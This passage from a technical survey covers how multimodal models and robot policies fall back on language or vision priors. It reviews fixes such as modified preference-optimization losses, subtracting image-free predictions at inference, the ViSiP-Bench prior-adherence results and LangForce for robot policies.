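where $s = \sigma(\beta R_w - \beta R_l)$ is the model's current probability that the preferred response is better. As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes the DPO loss. DPO pushes the two responses apart with strength $1-s$, and the new loss with strength $s^q(1-s)$. With $q = 0.5$, the push on a doubtful pair ($s = 0.1$) falls from 0.90 to 0.28, while the push on a clear pair ($s = 0.9$) barely changes. Training sets $q$ from the average difference between the responses in each batch, so that doubtful batches get a larger $q$.

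This protects correct guesses, but a pair may also be doubtful because the model has a strong and mistaken prior, and the loss reduces the update in both cases. Li and colleagues' weights instead leave the largest updates on pairs that the main model gets wrong.

On VLind-Bench, a test of language priors, DPO on the original data raised the 7-billion-parameter model's language-prior score from 0 to 25.4. Adding the new pairs to DPO raised it to 32.2, and the full method, which also modifies the loss, reached 44.0. Both the image-free responses and the modified loss therefore seem to help. The 13-billion-parameter model gained much less from the full method, which scored 25.1 compared with 21.2 for DPO, though it trained for one epoch instead of four.

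Zhang and colleagues also tested MDPO, which makes the preferred response less likely when the image is absent. It scored only 0.4 on the same test. Training a model this way doesn't necessarily stop it from giving a bad answer when the image is present. Chen and Li's penalty also makes the preferred response less likely without the image, but they evaluated it on hallucination benchmarks, not on VLind-Bench.

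### Subtracting the bias at answer time

Instead of changing the training, one can subtract the image-free prediction when the model answers. Counterfactual VQA did this with a trained question-only branch. In *Beyond Spurious Signals*, Wu, Huang and Wu (2025) adjust the answer probabilities of a large multimodal model with the formula

$$\tilde p = p_0 - \alpha\,p_i - \beta\,p_t.$$

Here $p_0$ comes from the full input, $p_t$ from the incidental parts of the text without the image, and $p_i$ from the incidental parts of the image without the text. To isolate the incidental parts, they use a multimodal model to mask the key phrases in the text, and they use attention to locate the important regions of the image, which they then alter. They choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on validation data.

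Suppose the text alone gives "yellow" 0.9 and "green" 0.1, $\beta$ is 0.5, and the image's incidental parts favor neither color, so their term can be ignored.

| Photograph | $p_0$, yellow | $p_0$, green | Yellow after subtraction | Green after subtraction | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green banana | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Green (corrected) |
| Yellow banana in poor light | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Green (spoiled) |

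With only two answers, the subtraction amounts to raising the threshold for "yellow" from 50% to 70%. This helps if most "yellow" answers with probabilities between those values are wrong and hurts if most are correct. The formula doesn't show whether the answer for a given photograph is wrong.

Generative models need the bias subtracted at every token. Some methods subtract logits, which is equivalent to dividing probabilities, and at full strength this can damage grammar. Suppose that after "The banana", the model gives "is" a probability of 0.95 and "peels" 0.002 with the photograph, and 0.97 and 0.001 without it. Dividing gives "is" a score of 0.98 and "peels" a score of 2, so "peels" ranks first and the sentence goes wrong. Dividing by the square root of the image-free probabilities instead gives scores of 0.96 and 0.06, which keeps "is" first.

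Wu and colleagues tested their formula on detecting sarcasm and sentiment in posts with images, not on VQA. For sarcasm, it raised the score of a fine-tuned Qwen2-VL from 86.74% to 87.68%. They also trained three versions of the model, called experts: a general one, one for image bias and one for text bias. The two debiasing experts train on ordinary examples and on incidental content paired with the wrong label. In a two-label task, this teaches them the reverse of the shortcut. A fourth network, the router, selects the experts for each answer, and their outputs are added with tuned weights.

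The full system reached 88.42%. A perfect router would have raised this to 92.40%, but that figure is optimistic because the rule defining the perfect choice compares the probability of the correct answer under each input, and the correct answer is unknown in real use. The trained router sent 88% of the examples that needed debiasing to the general expert alone. The system takes about three times as much computation to run as the original model.

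Changing the prompt produces a similar trade-off. The 2025 study *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, which tests models on medical images of unusual anatomy, used a prompt that said an image probably showed atypical anatomy and suggested an atypical answer. Accuracy rose on atypical images and fell on typical ones. But the suggested answer was correct for the atypical images, so the rise shows that the models followed the prompt, not that they examined the image more carefully.

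### How often models still follow the prior

Ma and colleagues built ViSiP-Bench to measure how often a model sticks with the answer it gave without the image when the image contradicts that answer. The benchmark has 4,500 multiple-choice questions about rare but possible scenes, such as a square watermelon. Each model first answers without the image, and the team discards the questions it gets right. Prior adherence is the rate at which the model repeats its original answers to the remaining questions after receiving the image.

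GPT-5.5 followed its prior least often of the 24 models tested, 26.0% of the time, compared with 28.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 30.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 answered 69.9% of the questions correctly, so about 87% of its errors matched its prior. If it had picked wrong options at random, only a third of its errors would have matched. A model may follow its prior because it can't make out the relevant detail or because it recognizes the detail and overrides it, and the rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

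Ma and colleagues conclude that larger models are no better at resisting their priors, but their overall figures mostly show the opposite:

| Model family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Prior adherence |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 2, 8, 14, 38 | 51.5%, 47.2%, 38.6%, 30.0% |
| InternVL3 | 2, 14, 38, 78 | 62.8%, 48.4%, 36.8%, 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3, 7, 32, 72 | 63.2%, 55.4%, 42.8%, 37.0% |
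| Qwen3.5 | 2, 9, 27 | 55.6%, 51.2%, 39.3% |

The only exception in the table is the step from 38 to 78 billion parameters in InternVL3. Their conclusion fits some question categories better than it fits the total. They also found that the image greatly changes larger models' confidence on more questions, but the share of questions on which it has little effect doesn't shrink correspondingly.

The team then compared several remedies on Qwen3-VL-8B. VCD subtracts the logits the model produces from a distorted image, and PAI subtracts text-only logits while increasing attention to the image. The Post-hoc method penalizes outputs that the model also favors when given an empty image. The last two columns show general benchmarks, which the team reports only for methods that change the model's weights.

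| Method | Prior adherence | Accuracy | MMMU-Pro | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.67 | 51.29 | 55.90 | 71.50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 47.71 | 43.11 | – | – |
| VCD | 39.15 | 55.48 | – | – |
| PAI | 39.01 | 55.23 | – | – |
| Noise-aware preference optimization | 37.09 | 57.34 | 49.51 | 66.00 |
| Post-hoc | 32.05 | 61.94 | 41.88 | 53.08 |
| MAPS | 35.09 | 59.01 | 56.84 | 71.68 |

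Subtraction lowered prior adherence by less than 4 points. Post-hoc lowered it the most but also lowered scores on the general benchmarks by 14 to 18 points. With Post-hoc, the model answered 385 ViSiP-Bench questions correctly without the image, up from 147. Those questions have deliberately unexpected answers, so the increase suggests that training damaged the model's ordinary knowledge.

MAPS, the team's own method, adds knowledge instead of suppressing the prior. It finds beliefs that the model gives more than 90% probability without an image, then fine-tunes the model on sentences describing real exceptions. It nearly matched Post-hoc on ViSiP-Bench with almost no loss elsewhere. But Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both the training sentences and the scenarios behind the benchmark. The team kept the two sets separate, but similarities between them could still have raised MAPS's score.

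### Robot policies and the vision-only prior

For robots that follow spoken or written instructions, the shortcut is often visual. If every training scene with a closed cabinet comes with the instruction to open it, the robot can ignore the instruction. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy, the network that chooses the robot's movements, without instructions. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same policy with instructions. On LIBERO Goal, where one scene can go with several tasks, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% with instructions. Ordinary training therefore teaches the policy to use language when the scene alone doesn't determine the task.

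LangForce aims to increase

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid v, \ell)}{p(a \mid v)},$$

which is large when the instruction $\ell$ makes the action $a$ much likelier than the image $v$ does alone. One network estimates both probabilities. It summarizes its input in 64 special tokens, which can use only what comes before them. Placing them before the instruction gives the vision-only prediction, and placing them after it gives the full one. As in RUBi, the biased branch's action loss sends no gradient back into the shared network.

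On SimplerEnv, a simulated test that looks different from the training scenes, success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, though it is less clear why. In practice, Lian and colleagues replace the ratio with a loss for predicting the instruction from the image and the vision-only tokens. Those tokens have no access to the instruction, so they can't add information about it that the image lacks.

Other robotics work makes the correction at run time or keeps the prior. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) computes one action with the instruction and one without it, then amplifies the difference. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) treats the vision-only policy as useful knowledge of what a robot can do in a scene and uses language to choose among those actions. *APT* (2026) does the same in two stages. It first trains the action network on half the data without language, then adds instructions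 and trains on all of the data.
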